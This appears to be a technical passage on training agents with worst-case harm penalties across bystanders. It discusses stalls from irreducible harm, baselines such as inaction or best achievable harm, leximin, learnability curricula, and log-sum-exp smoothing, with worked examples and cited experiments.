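A penalty can stop falling even when the harm is reducible, because the agent may not have learned how to reduce it. Suppose another action, Help C, would lower C's harm to 0, but the agent currently takes it in only one episode in a thousand. A batch of 64 episodes has a 94% chance of not including Help C, and in such a batch C's harm looks irreducible.

Harm can also be reducible only at another bystander's expense, as it is for A and B at the coin toss.

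| Kind of harm | Gradient of that bystander's own harm | What would lower the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | Zero at every policy | Nothing |
| Not yet learned | Tiny, and usually zero in a sampled batch | Exploration or demonstrations |
| In conflict | Large, but other bystanders' gradients cancel it | Accepting more harm to someone else |

The designer can recognise a conflict by computing each bystander's gradient separately. It is harder to tell whether harm is irreducible or the agent just hasn't learned to reduce it yet, because episodes from the current policy look the same in both cases.

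For example, in GRPO, a common way to train language models, the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between the attempts' scores. If every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the gradient is zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same happens under three other algorithms. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such problems are out of reach. They sampled up to 256 attempts per problem, picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, and briefly trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions before returning to reinforcement learning.

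After three rounds of this, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. A little outside help therefore made some of the "impossible" problems learnable, so a designer would have been wrong to give up on them because their gradients were zero.

### Mazes that stop the training

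The closest experimental evidence on irreducible harm comes from unsupervised environment design, where an adversary chooses the environments, or levels, on which an agent trains. The adversary often chooses levels with high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that choosing levels this way can make training stall.

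The illustration has two kinds of level. In a T-maze, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor, and the agent can't see which. It gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. It can only guess, which earns 0 on average, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret is 1. In an ordinary maze, the agent can find the goal and earn 0.9, so the regret is at most 0.9 even if it always fails.

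The adversary chooses the level with the highest regret, so it eventually chooses only T-mazes. The agent has nothing left to learn there, and it may never learn to solve ordinary mazes because it rarely sees one. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the expected regret on any mixture of levels into the agent's shortfall from the best single policy for that mixture and the irreducible regret that even this policy has. Training can reduce only the shortfall. For an agent that guesses in an even mixture of T-mazes, the shortfall is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), irreducible regret appears only when situations that look the same to the agent call for different actions.

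Beukman and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). It first trains the agent against an adversary that chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret. It then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels and starts a new adversary, which may choose only levels the agent can tell apart from them. The agent trains on the new levels, and the process repeats. If every round reaches equilibrium, the original limit on regret still holds, and no round raises the largest regret among the levels that earlier adversaries left out.

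In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. The comparison method, Robust PLR, stores high-regret levels and trains only on those. It soon trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and ReMiDi solved more of the ordinary test mazes. The difference was larger in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. Both agents did no better than guessing when the answer was hidden. When it was shown, ReMiDi's agent was always right, but the Robust PLR agent still chose roughly at random because it had hardly ever trained on such levels.

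The experimenters also trained simulated robots to walk. On some levels the robot had to walk despite disturbances, and on others it had to guess a hidden correct action and received a very large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Trained on highest regret | Trained on lowest return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
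| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Training on the lowest return failed in the same way, and it is the closest match to a worst-case harm penalty because it uses raw outcomes. But Beukman and colleagues built these environments to have a lot of irreducible regret. They say irreducible regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level.

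Levels also differ from bystanders in that an agent plays only one level per episode, while bystanders share episodes. The agent therefore gets no experience of the levels that the adversary ignores, but every episode records the harm to A and B, even while C sets the penalty. The designer can start using those records at any time, which makes the problem easier to solve. However, ReMiDi's way of protecting earlier progress fails if C is present in every episode, because freezing the agent's behaviour wherever C appears would leave nothing to train.

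### Comparing with doing nothing

One remedy is to charge the agent only for harm it adds. If $H_i^0$ is the harm that bystander $i$ would suffer if the agent did nothing, the penalty becomes

$$\max_i \max(0,\; H_i - H_i^0).$$

If inaction leaves A and B unharmed and C with a harm of 4, then C's added harm is always 0, so the agent faces the original problem with two bystanders.

Harm has to be measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, not against the starting state. If C slips during the episode, a comparison with the starting state penalizes the agent for the fall, and C's harm is again the largest. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that comparing with the starting state also encourages interference, such as taking away a meal someone is eating.

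Measuring harm against a world in which the agent never acted has its own loophole. Suppose the robot pulls B out of the way of a car that would have caused a harm of 10. It can then harm B by up to 10 without penalty, because B is no worse off than if the robot had never acted. Comparing each action with inaction at that same step closes the loophole, because the baseline then includes the rescue. But some harm comes later, as when someone trips over a parcel that the robot left on the pavement. To count that harm, the designer has to simulate what happens after each action if the agent then stops. Naiff and Goel point out that the simulation has to run long enough for delayed effects to appear.

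*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If the robot is already rolling towards A and would cause a harm of 3 by doing nothing, then Spare B adds no harm to anyone. The agent can choose Spare B in every episode, and A suffers a harm of 3 each time.

The designer also needs to know what would have happened to the bystander under a different action. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm to an individual as how much worse their outcome is under the chosen action than under an alternative. Outside a simulator, only one of these outcomes occurs. The designer can estimate the average difference from separate runs, but can't tell from them whether a particular bystander would have been fine under the alternative.

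Some stalls remain even with a perfect baseline. If every way of doing the task harms C by 4 and doing nothing harms C by 0, the added harm is 4 however the agent does the task. If C would suffer 4 without the agent but the agent could prevent it, the penalty gives the agent no reason to help.

### Subtracting the best achievable outcome

The designer can instead subtract the lowest harm that any available policy achieves for each bystander:

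$$\max_i\,(H_i - H_i^*), \qquad H_i^* = \min_\pi H_i(\pi).$$

C's excess harm is then 0 if nothing can be done, and 4 if the agent could have prevented all of it.

Statisticians have studied the same change for worst-group training, where a model learns to minimise its loss on the worst of several groups of data. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two groups. Every value in one group is 0.1, and the values in the other are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must estimate the mean as either 0.3 or 0.6, using the same estimate for both groups, and its loss is the average squared error.

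| Estimate | Loss on constant group | Loss on random group | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The random group corresponds to C because its loss is at least 0.25 whatever the model does. Ordinary worst-group training results in 0.6, which lowers that group's loss by 0.03 but raises the other group's by 0.21. Training on excess loss results in 0.3. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the subtraction as removing each group's intrinsic difficulty. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) proves a related result for linear regression, where noise that cancels out of the excess loss can still lead to a poor choice under ordinary worst-case training.

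In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) chose training levels for a robot navigation task by the agent's failure rate. This worked badly when some levels were impossible, because those always had the highest failure rate. When they allowed only solvable levels, choosing by failure rate performed as well as the best method they tested.

They could check whether a level was solvable, but $H_i^*$ is usually much harder to find. The designer has to train a separate policy for each bystander, and if that policy isn't optimal, its estimate of $H_i^*$ is too high. If the policy trained for C never learns to choose Help C, the estimate is 4 and C's excess harm appears to be 0. The agent then ignores a harm it could have prevented. Estimates that take less computation can be worse. Rutherford and colleagues found that two standard approximations of regret mostly tracked how often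 the agent succeeded, so the agent kept practising levels it had already mastered.

Even perfect estimates don't guarantee a useful signal, because harms that are avoidable one at a time may not be avoidable together. Suppose the robot must also pass close to either D or E in every episode, and whoever it passes suffers 10. The best achievable harm is 0 for each of them, so subtracting it changes nothing, but no policy can bring both averages below 5. The excess harms of A and B are at most 4, so once again reducing them doesn't lower the penalty. The T-mazes have the same problem, since the agent could have zero regret on either one but not on both.

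Training on excess harm can also favour a policy few people would choose. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one option gives two groups losses of 0.50 and 0.90, and a second gives them 0.51 and 0.40 (using 0.01 for a small number in the original). The lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.40, so the largest excess is 0.50 for the first option and 0.51 for the second. Training on excess loss therefore picks the first option, which lowers the first group's loss by 0.01 and raises the second group's by 0.50 compared with the second option.

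### Moving on to the next worst-off

A more direct approach is to accept that C is at 4 and then help whoever is next. The designer first finds the lowest possible worst harm, then minimises the next-largest harm among the policies that achieve it, and so on. This rule is called leximin when applied to welfare. In the running example, A and B are next, and the agent learns the coin toss. The method also works when D and E are included, since it holds them at 5 and C at 4 before moving on to A and B.

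This rule doesn't need a baseline or best achievable outcomes, but the designer does need to know when a harm has reached its minimum. If the designer moves on to the next stage before the agent has discovered Help C, C's harm stays at 4. A strict version of the rule would also choose a policy that lowers C's harm from 4 to 3.999 even if it raises A's to 3.9, so the designer again needs a tolerance, larger than the noise in the estimates. Each stage also adds a constraint that later training must not break.

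Solving the problem afresh at each point in an episode is risky. Beukman and colleagues describe an agent that sees a clue that is right 99% of the time, then has to bet $100 on which of two levels it is in. Betting on the clue gives a worst-case regret of $2. But if the agent applies the worst-case rule after seeing the clue, it ignores how likely each level is, so it bets at random and has a worst-case regret of $100. The designer should therefore carry out each stage over whole episodes.

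### Adding a little average harm

The cheapest remedy is to add a small multiple of the average harm:

$$\max_i H_i + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H_i .$$

Giving average harm a weight $\mu$ in the penalty needs no new estimates. It also lets every bystander whose harm can change affect the gradient, as does softening the maximum. In the running example with C, Rush has an average harm of 4, compared with 2.33 for Spare A or Spare B. If the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 1, any $\mu$ above 0.06 makes Rush's extra penalty larger than its extra task reward of 0.1.

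The extra term barely changes the objective when the worst-off bystander can be helped. With $\mu = 0.1$, the agent still reduces the worst harm by 1 unless doing so raises the average harm by more than 10. But the term doesn't protect the worse-off of A and B, because always choosing Spare A produces the same average harm as the coin toss.

A small $\mu$ also gives a weak signal. With three bystanders and $\mu = 0.1$, A's harm has a weight of about 0.03 and C's about 1.03. If both harms are equally noisy, the agent needs roughly a thousand times as many episodes to learn about A as it would with equal weights.

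No experiment has tested this term on a worst-case harm penalty. The nearest evidence is from level selection, where training on some randomly chosen levels is similar to adding an average. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that favour high-scoring levels tend to work best when the agent also trains on unfiltered ones. Half of the levels in Rutherford and colleagues' method are random by default, which is much more than a small extra term.

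### Training where the agent can still learn

Rutherford and colleagues' method drops the worst case as the guide to training and looks for levels the agent can sometimes solve. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. Choosing levels this way gave better results than earlier methods on the hardest solvable levels in robot navigation and two maze environments.

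Recent work on language models uses the same idea to choose problems. *ThinkPrior* (2026) defines learnability as the chance that a group of attempts includes both a success and a failure. With eight attempts, that chance is 99.2% at $p = 0.5$ but only 33.7% at $p = 0.05$. The estimates soon go out of date, so *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) tracks how each problem's success rate changes as the model learns.

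The benefits are uneven. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that choosing problems with a predicted success rate near one half helped two of six models. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, and none was among the best in every test. Starting on easy terrain often mattered more than the scoring rule. Using learnability gave Monette and colleagues their best results in one maze environment, but in another, where they could calculate regret exactly, training on regret did far better on the hardest solvable levels.

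For bystanders, $p$ would be the share of episodes in which a bystander escapes harm. A bystander like C, whom the agent always harms or never helps, then has a learnability of zero, so the agent can concentrate on A and B. But a bystander whom the agent could help and hasn't yet learned to help also has a learnability of zero. If C instead escapes harm by chance in half of the episodes, C's learnability is at its maximum even though the agent can't affect the outcome. Similarly, an agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half of the time, so a designer who selects levels by learnability would keep sending it back there.

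## What do softmin and log-sum-exp change, and what do they cost?

A penalty based on the largest harm is hard to train on mainly because it puts all its weight on the most-harmed bystander and none on the others. Log-sum-exp replaces the maximum with a smooth function that gives every bystander some weight. Increasing the inverse temperature $\beta$ makes this function follow the maximum more closely, which brings back most of the maximum's problems.

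### The formula and its error

For expected harms $H_1, \dots, H_K$ and any $\beta > 0$, log-sum-exp is

$$L_\beta(H) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\beta H_i}.$$

The sum includes a term for the largest harm, and none of its $K$ terms is larger than that one. It therefore lies between $e^{\beta \max_i H_i}$ and $K$ times that amount. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\max_i H_i \;\le\; L_\beta(H) \;\le\; \max_i H_i + \frac{\log K}{\beta}.$$

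The matching softmin of welfare is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{-\beta u_i}$. If $u_i = c - H_i$, the softmin equals $c - L_\beta(H)$, so raising it is the same as lowering log-sum-exp.

The bound also applies to the trained policy. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that minimises log-sum-exp and $\pi^*$ the policy with the lowest worst average harm. Then

$$\max_i H_i(\pi_\beta) \le L_\beta(\pi_\beta) \le L_\beta(\pi^*) \le \max_i H_i(\pi^*) + \frac{\log K}{\beta}.$$

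A designer with ten bystanders needs $\beta = 23$ to guarantee a worst average harm within 0.1 of the best possible. With a thousand bystanders, $\beta = 69$ is enough.

In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) use almost the same formula to train models on a fixed dataset. They call it a tilted loss, write $t$ for $\beta$, and average the exponentials instead of adding them. Averaging subtracts the constant $\log K/\beta$, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Their loss approaches the plain average as $t$ goes to 0 and the maximum as $t$ goes to infinity.

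### Some weight for everyone

The gradient of log-sum-exp is a weighted sum of all the bystanders' gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta L_\beta = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \nabla_\theta H_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\beta H_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta H_j}}.$$

The table shows the weights for three bystanders with harms of 5, 4 and 1.

| $\beta$ | Weight on 5 | Weight on 4 | Weight on 1 | $L_\beta$ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
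| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 14.46 | 10.99 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 5.33 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 | 5.001 | 0.22 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the agent trains on something close to total harm, and at $\beta = 5$ nearly all the weight is on the most-harmed bystander. The large value of 14.46 is not a problem by itself, because most of it is the constant $\log 3/\beta$, and only differences between harms affect the weights. Each extra $1/\beta$ of harm multiplies a bystander's weight relative to the others by about 2.7.

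Unlike the maximum, log-sum-exp also depends on how many people are harmed. If three pedestrians each suffer 1.8 and a fourth suffers 2, then at $\beta = 1$ the three together get 71% of the weight. In general, $m$ equally harmed people together get more weight than one other person unless that person's harm is higher by at least $\log m/\beta$.

The weights also have an interpretation in terms of the game between the policy and an adversary. Log-sum-exp equals

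$$\max_{w}\Big\{\sum_i w_i H_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\log w_i\Big\},$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The second term pays the adversary for keeping its weights spread out. The payment is zero for one-hot weights and $\log K/\beta$ for equal ones, which is where the error bound comes from. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give the equivalent formula for tilted losses, in which the adversary pays a charge for moving away from equal weights.

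ERAM's adversary receives the same bonus, with $\tau_w = 1/\beta$. (Byeon and colleagues use $\beta$ for a different quantity, a power.) If the policy stopped changing, ERAM's weights would settle at exactly the log-sum-exp weights. Log-sum-exp recomputes its weights in full after every update, so they don't depend on earlier weights.

### What softening does to the swings

In the two-action example, A's average harm is $3(1-p)$ and B's is $3p$. With the hard maximum, the gradient is always 3 or −3. With log-sum-exp it is

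$$3\,(w_B - w_A) = 3\tanh\!\big(1.5\,\beta\,(2p-1)\big),$$

which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches one half. Close to the solution the gradient is about $9\beta(p - \tfrac12)$, so a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the coin toss by $1 - 9\eta\beta$. Training settles if this factor is between −1 and 1. For a step size of 0.1, that means $\beta$ has to be below about 2.2.

| $\beta$ | Factor per update near the solution | After 10 updates from $p = 0.6$ |
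|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | $p = 0.54$ |
| 1 | 0.10 | $p = 0.50$ |
| 2 | −0.80 | $p = 0.51$ |
| 5 | −3.50 | Still alternating |

At $\beta = 5$ the agent ends up switching between $p = 0.65$ and $p = 0.35$, with a worst average harm of about 1.94 each time. That is about as bad as with the hard maximum, where the worst average harm alternated between 1.8 and 2.1.

The same limit applies in larger problems. Li and colleagues show that the curvature of a tilted loss is the weighted average of the individual losses' curvatures, plus $t$ times the weighted variance of their gradients. They therefore use a step size of $1/(C_1 + C_2 t)$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $t$. The variance term is large when bystanders' interests conflict. If slowing down helps every bystander equally, the gradients agree, the variance term is zero, and a large $\beta$ does not require smaller steps.

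In this symmetric example, the softened solution is the coin toss at any $\beta$. In other examples, softening makes the solution less accurate, just as ERAM's entropy term does with $\tau_w = 1/\beta$. In the earlier example where Spare A harms B by 3 and Spare B harms A by 1, the worst average harm is $0.27/\beta$ above the best possible 0.75. Once $\beta$ falls below about 1.1, the penalty has the same effect as a penalty on total harm.

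Smoothing can also make training faster, though by less than convergence results for the smoothed objective suggest. Fernando and colleagues smooth their penalty on the least-learned input with log-sum-exp and prove that gradient descent gets within $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point in about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. That result holds $\beta$ fixed and measures progress on the smoothed objective. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the original maximum, the designer has to raise $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ and reduce the step size to match. In a convex problem, plain gradient descent then takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, as many as it would without smoothing. Accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum, reduces this to about $1/\varepsilon$ if the gradients are exact.

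### A weak signal when somebody can't be helped

Log-sum-exp never gives a bystander zero weight, so in principle it fixes the stall caused by irreducible harm. But the weight on bystanders with less harm can be tiny in practice. In the two-action example at $p = 0.6$, A and B have average harms of 1.2 and 1.8, while an added bystander C always has a harm of 4.

| $\beta$ | Gradient without C | Gradient with C |
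|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.72 | 0.00005 |

A larger $\beta$ would always strengthen the signal if C were absent, but with C the signal is strongest at about $\beta = 0.6$. A smaller $\beta$ barely distinguishes A from B, and a larger one gives C nearly all the weight. At $\beta = 1$, the gradient is about one-seventh of what it would be without C. If the noise stayed the same, the agent would need nearly 50 times as many episodes to detect the gradient.

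Even so, the softened penalty can rule out the worst behaviour at a fairly high $\beta$. In the earlier example, Rush raised the harms to A and B to 4 each in return for 0.1 more task reward. At $\beta = 5$, log-sum-exp is 4.22 for Rush and almost exactly 4 for the coin toss. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the difference outweighs the extra reward for $\beta$ up to about 11. Softening also favours the coin toss over always sparing A (4.15 against 4.33 at $\beta = 1$), whereas adding a little average harm to the penalty does not.

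If the designer knows the lowest achievable harm for each bystander, subtracting it before softening restores most of the signal. Fernando and colleagues use this kind of subtraction inside their log-sum-exp. In the example, the subtraction leaves C with zero excess harm and raises the gradient at $\beta = 1$ from 0.13 to 0.79.

### Choosing β

No value of $\beta$ gives accuracy, stability and a strong signal at once. With A, B and C, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if $\beta$ is at least 11, but the gradient at $p = 0.6$ is strongest at $\beta = 0.6$. Even without C, stability at a step size of 0.1 rules out $\beta$ above 2.2. The symmetric example shows that the bound is pessimistic, but a designer who relies on a smaller $\beta$ has to check the worst average harm directly.

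The right value of $\beta$ also depends on the units of harm, because the formula uses $\beta$ only as a multiplier of harm. If a designer switches from recording damage in dollars to cents, $\beta = 1$ has the effect that $\beta = 100$ had before. To choose a value, the designer can decide how large a gap in harm should make one bystander count ten times as much as another, and then set $\beta$ to 2.3 divided by that gap.

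Normalising the harms can bring back the kink if the designer divides them by their current standard deviation across bystanders. With two bystanders, the standard deviation is half the gap between their harms, so the normalised gap is always 2. At $\beta = 1$, the worse-off bystander then gets a weight of 0.88 however small the real gap is, and the weights jump when the order changes. In the two-action example, the gradient is always 2.28 or −2.28, so training swings again. Dividing by a fixed amount, such as a harm the designer considers serious, does not cause this. Dividing each bystander's harm by a different amount changes who counts as worst-off, so it is a decision about priorities as well as a technical one.

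Another option is to raise $\beta$ during training. The agent starts with a smooth objective and large steps, and the objective later moves closer to the true maximum. In the example with harms of 3 and 1, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 20 cuts the error in the worst average harm from 0.14 to 0.01. The step size has to fall as $\beta$ rises, and in the symmetric example $\beta = 20$ requires steps below 0.011. For a related reason, Li and colleagues start the tilt $t$ at zero and lower it gradually when they use negative values, which make the objective non-convex.

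A rising $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem of irreducible harm, though. The agent may learn to treat A and B well while $\beta$ is small, but once $\beta$ passes 11, the penalty no longer outweighs the reward for Rush, and further training can undo what the agent learned. The designer has to stop raising $\beta$ before that point or remove C's irreducible harm from the penalty.

### Weights from noisy estimates

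Log-sum-exp reduces the overestimate that comes from taking the largest of several noisy harms. If each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta\sigma$ is small, the average overestimate is about

$$\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_i w_i^2\Big).$$

For ten equally harmed bystanders with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the bias of log-sum-exp is about 0.11, compared with 0.77 for the hard maximum. It also falls as $1/n$ with the number of episodes $n$, while the hard maximum's bias at a tie falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

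But the exponential inflates noisier harm estimates more, on average. If the errors in the estimated harm $\hat H_i$ are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, they multiply the average of $e^{\beta \hat H_i}$ by $e^{\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the wheelchair user, whose estimate comes from a single episode, and 0.125 for everyone else. At $\beta = 1$, noise inflates the wheelchair user's exponential by 65% on average and the others' by less than 1%. At $\beta = 5$, the wheelchair user's average is multiplied by about 270,000, mainly because of rare batches with extreme errors, and in most batches the exponential is nowhere near that high.

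Li and colleagues face a milder version of this problem when a dataset is too large to process at every step. Computing the weights requires the sum of the exponentials over all examples, so Li and colleagues keep a running estimate and update it from each mini-batch. They average the exponentials rather than the logarithms, which keeps the estimate unbiased as long as the model does not change. Their convergence proof uses one mini-batch for the weights and a second, independent one for the gradient, but in their tests a single mini-batch worked about as well.

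The guarantee weakens quickly as the tilt $t$ grows. For strongly convex losses, one term in the bound contains the factor $e^{2tR}$, where $R$ is the range of possible losses. When $R = 5$, this factor is about 22,000 at $t = 1$ and $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $t = 5$. The problem is harder for an agent, because each bystander's harm is an average over episodes, whereas a model's loss on one example can be calculated exactly. Iqbal and Rainforth propose log-sum-exp for policies that must serve several decision makers, but did not train a neural policy on it.

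### Softening averages or softening episodes

As with the hard maximum, it matters whether the designer averages over episodes before or after applying the formula. There are now three natural versions:

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h_i]}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{\beta h_i}\Big], \qquad \frac1\beta\log\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta h_i}\big].$$

The first averages each bystander's harm across episodes before taking a soft maximum over bystanders, while the second takes the soft maximum in each episode and then averages the results. The third takes exponentials in each episode and the logarithm only after averaging, which makes it sensitive to any variation in a bystander's harm across episodes. For small $\beta$, it treats each bystander's harm as roughly its average plus $\beta/2$ times its variance.

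The table compares three policies at $\beta = 1$. "Both or neither" is a new policy that harms A and B by 3 each in half the episodes and harms nobody in the rest.

| Policy | Soften averages | Soften each episode | Average the exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between Spare A and Spare B | 2.19 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Both or neither | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.05 |
| Split | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |

Softening the averages does not penalise variation between episodes, so the two random policies get the same score. Softening each episode penalises variation in who gets hurt but not variation that affects everyone equally. Averaging the exponentials penalises both kinds and gives Split the best score. A low $\beta$ can hide these differences. When $\beta$ is below about 0.48, even the version that softens each episode ranks the coin toss above Split, because it is then close to a penalty on total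 harm.

The choice of algorithm depends on the same considerations as for the hard maximum. The standard policy gradient works for the second version and for the sum inside the third version's logarithm, but both generally need running totals in the state. The first version doesn't need running totals, but the agent has to keep re-estimating that version's weights.

### Evidence from tilted losses

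The clearest results on how the solution changes with $\beta$ come from supervised learning. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that as the tilt $t$ rises, the largest loss and the variance of the losses at the solution never increase, while the average loss never decreases.

The method also took little compute to run. For positive tilts, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 200 and chose among them on validation data. At every value they tested, positive or negative, training took at most twice as many iterations as ordinary training. In the later paper, total running time was within two to three times that of ordinary training. These increases are much smaller than the theory for large $t$ allows, but every loss came from a fixed dataset. An agent's harms change as its policy changes, and it has to run new episodes to measure them.

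Their experiments with negative tilts, which reduce the weight of large losses, point to a risk for harm penalties. In a drug-discovery task, they replaced 80% of the training targets with random values. A model trained with $t = -2$ had a test error of 1.68, compared with 4.74 for ordinary training and 1.04 for a model trained only on the clean examples. So reducing the weight of large losses helps when they come from bad data, but a worst-case harm penalty has to give large harms more weight. If a faulty sensor reports a harm of 8 for the bystander whose true harm is 1 in the first table, that bystander's weight at $\beta = 1$ rises from 0.01 to 0.94.

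Li and colleagues also define a group version, which averages the losses within each group and then tilts across groups. This is the same as applying log-sum-exp to the groups' average harms, except that each group's weight is also proportional to its size. A group with 1% of the data therefore needs an average loss $4.6/t$ higher than a group with the other 99% to receive the same weight. Leaving out the group sizes would better protect a bystander who is rarely present.

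Too much smoothing can remove the benefit of a worst-case term. When Fernando and colleagues trained a network to recognise emotions from audio and video, their smoothed worst-case penalty reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for equal weights on all the losses and 60.3% for ordinary joint training. Accuracy dropped sharply when $\beta$ was too low, because the heavier smoothing stopped the penalty from concentrating on the input the network had learned least well. On a humour-detection task, where the inputs were less unbalanced, the penalty beat equal weights by only about one percentage point.

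### Soft maximin in gridworlds

The closest experiments in reinforcement learning are about agents that should avoid side effects. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, gave an agent one objective for its task and another for its impact on the environment. They transformed each value with a concave function and added the results. The simplest function is exponential loss aversion, or ELA:

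$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}.$$

Ranking actions by the sum of these values gives the same order as ranking them by softmin with $\beta = 1$, because taking a logarithm preserves order. Their preferred function, SFELLA, uses $\ln(1+x)$ for positive values so the agent keeps some incentive to pursue large gains. For bystanders who can only be harmed, $x$ is never positive, so the two functions are identical.

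The experimenters applied the functions to Q-values when the agent chose an action, so only the ranking of the actions mattered. Under policy gradients, leaving out the logarithm would greatly change the size of the updates. For harms of 5, 4 and 1, the weights on the bystanders' gradients would be 148, 55 and 2.7 instead of summing to 1, and a moderate rise in one harm could make the update several times larger.

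In the main test, an agent carries bottles along a short corridor and may drop one when it is holding two. Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a thresholded method, which first brings the impact objective up to a set level and only then pursues the task. They ran 5,000 training episodes and repeated each condition 100 times. When dropped bottles broke, SFELLA learned faster.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas explain why in a longer article. Some of the thresholded agents stopped improving at deliveries for about 2,000 episodes, because every way of finishing the task carried too much risk of a broken bottle. SFELLA always gave the task some weight, so it kept learning. SFELLA's performance fell when the experimenters rounded the values more coarsely before applying the function, which supports this explanation. But both methods ended up equally good in three of the four gridworlds,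 and the thresholded method did better in the fourth, a box-pushing puzzle. ELA did well only in the breakable-bottles task.

The results also depended on the units. The experimenters multiplied the impact rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. In 16 rescaled tests, SFELLA beat the thresholded method five times and lost twice. The experimenters had designed SFELLA for values between about −3 and 3, but the rewards in these environments varied far more widely. They proposed a separate scaling factor for each objective but left them all at 1 in the experiments.

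Smith and colleagues tested the effect of a function levelling off in a foraging task with food, drink and gold. They compared SFELLA with MORE, an earlier function that produces the same behaviour as ELA. When gold was 16 times as valuable as food, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold, and the MORE agent spent 40. The SFELLA agent gave up only a little food and drink to do this.

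These experiments support the idea that a smooth objective can prevent stalls, but they used small gridworlds with two or three objectives and no policy gradients. They don't show how log-sum-exp behaves with many bystanders or a neural policy.

### Other ways to soften the maximum

Log-sum-exp always shifts the solution slightly unless the harms are symmetric. Some alternatives keep the maximin solution exactly, provided the adversary can still choose the weights $w^*$ that support it. Under these weights, no policy has a weighted harm below $v^*$, the lowest possible worst average harm. If the adversary can choose only from a set of weights that includes $w^*$, every policy scores at least $v^*$, because the adversary can choose $w^*$. The maximin policy scores at most $v^*$, because no weighted average exceeds the largest harm. So the maximin policy is still optimal, although others may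 tie with it.

Averaging the worst $k$ harms is one such limit, since no bystander's weight can exceed $1/k$. Statisticians call the general version conditional value at risk. Zimmer and colleagues use another such limit, the rank-based generalised Gini weights. In the example with harms of 3 and 1, the supporting weights are 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. Rank weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore keep the maximin solution, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 lead the agent to choose Spare B every time.

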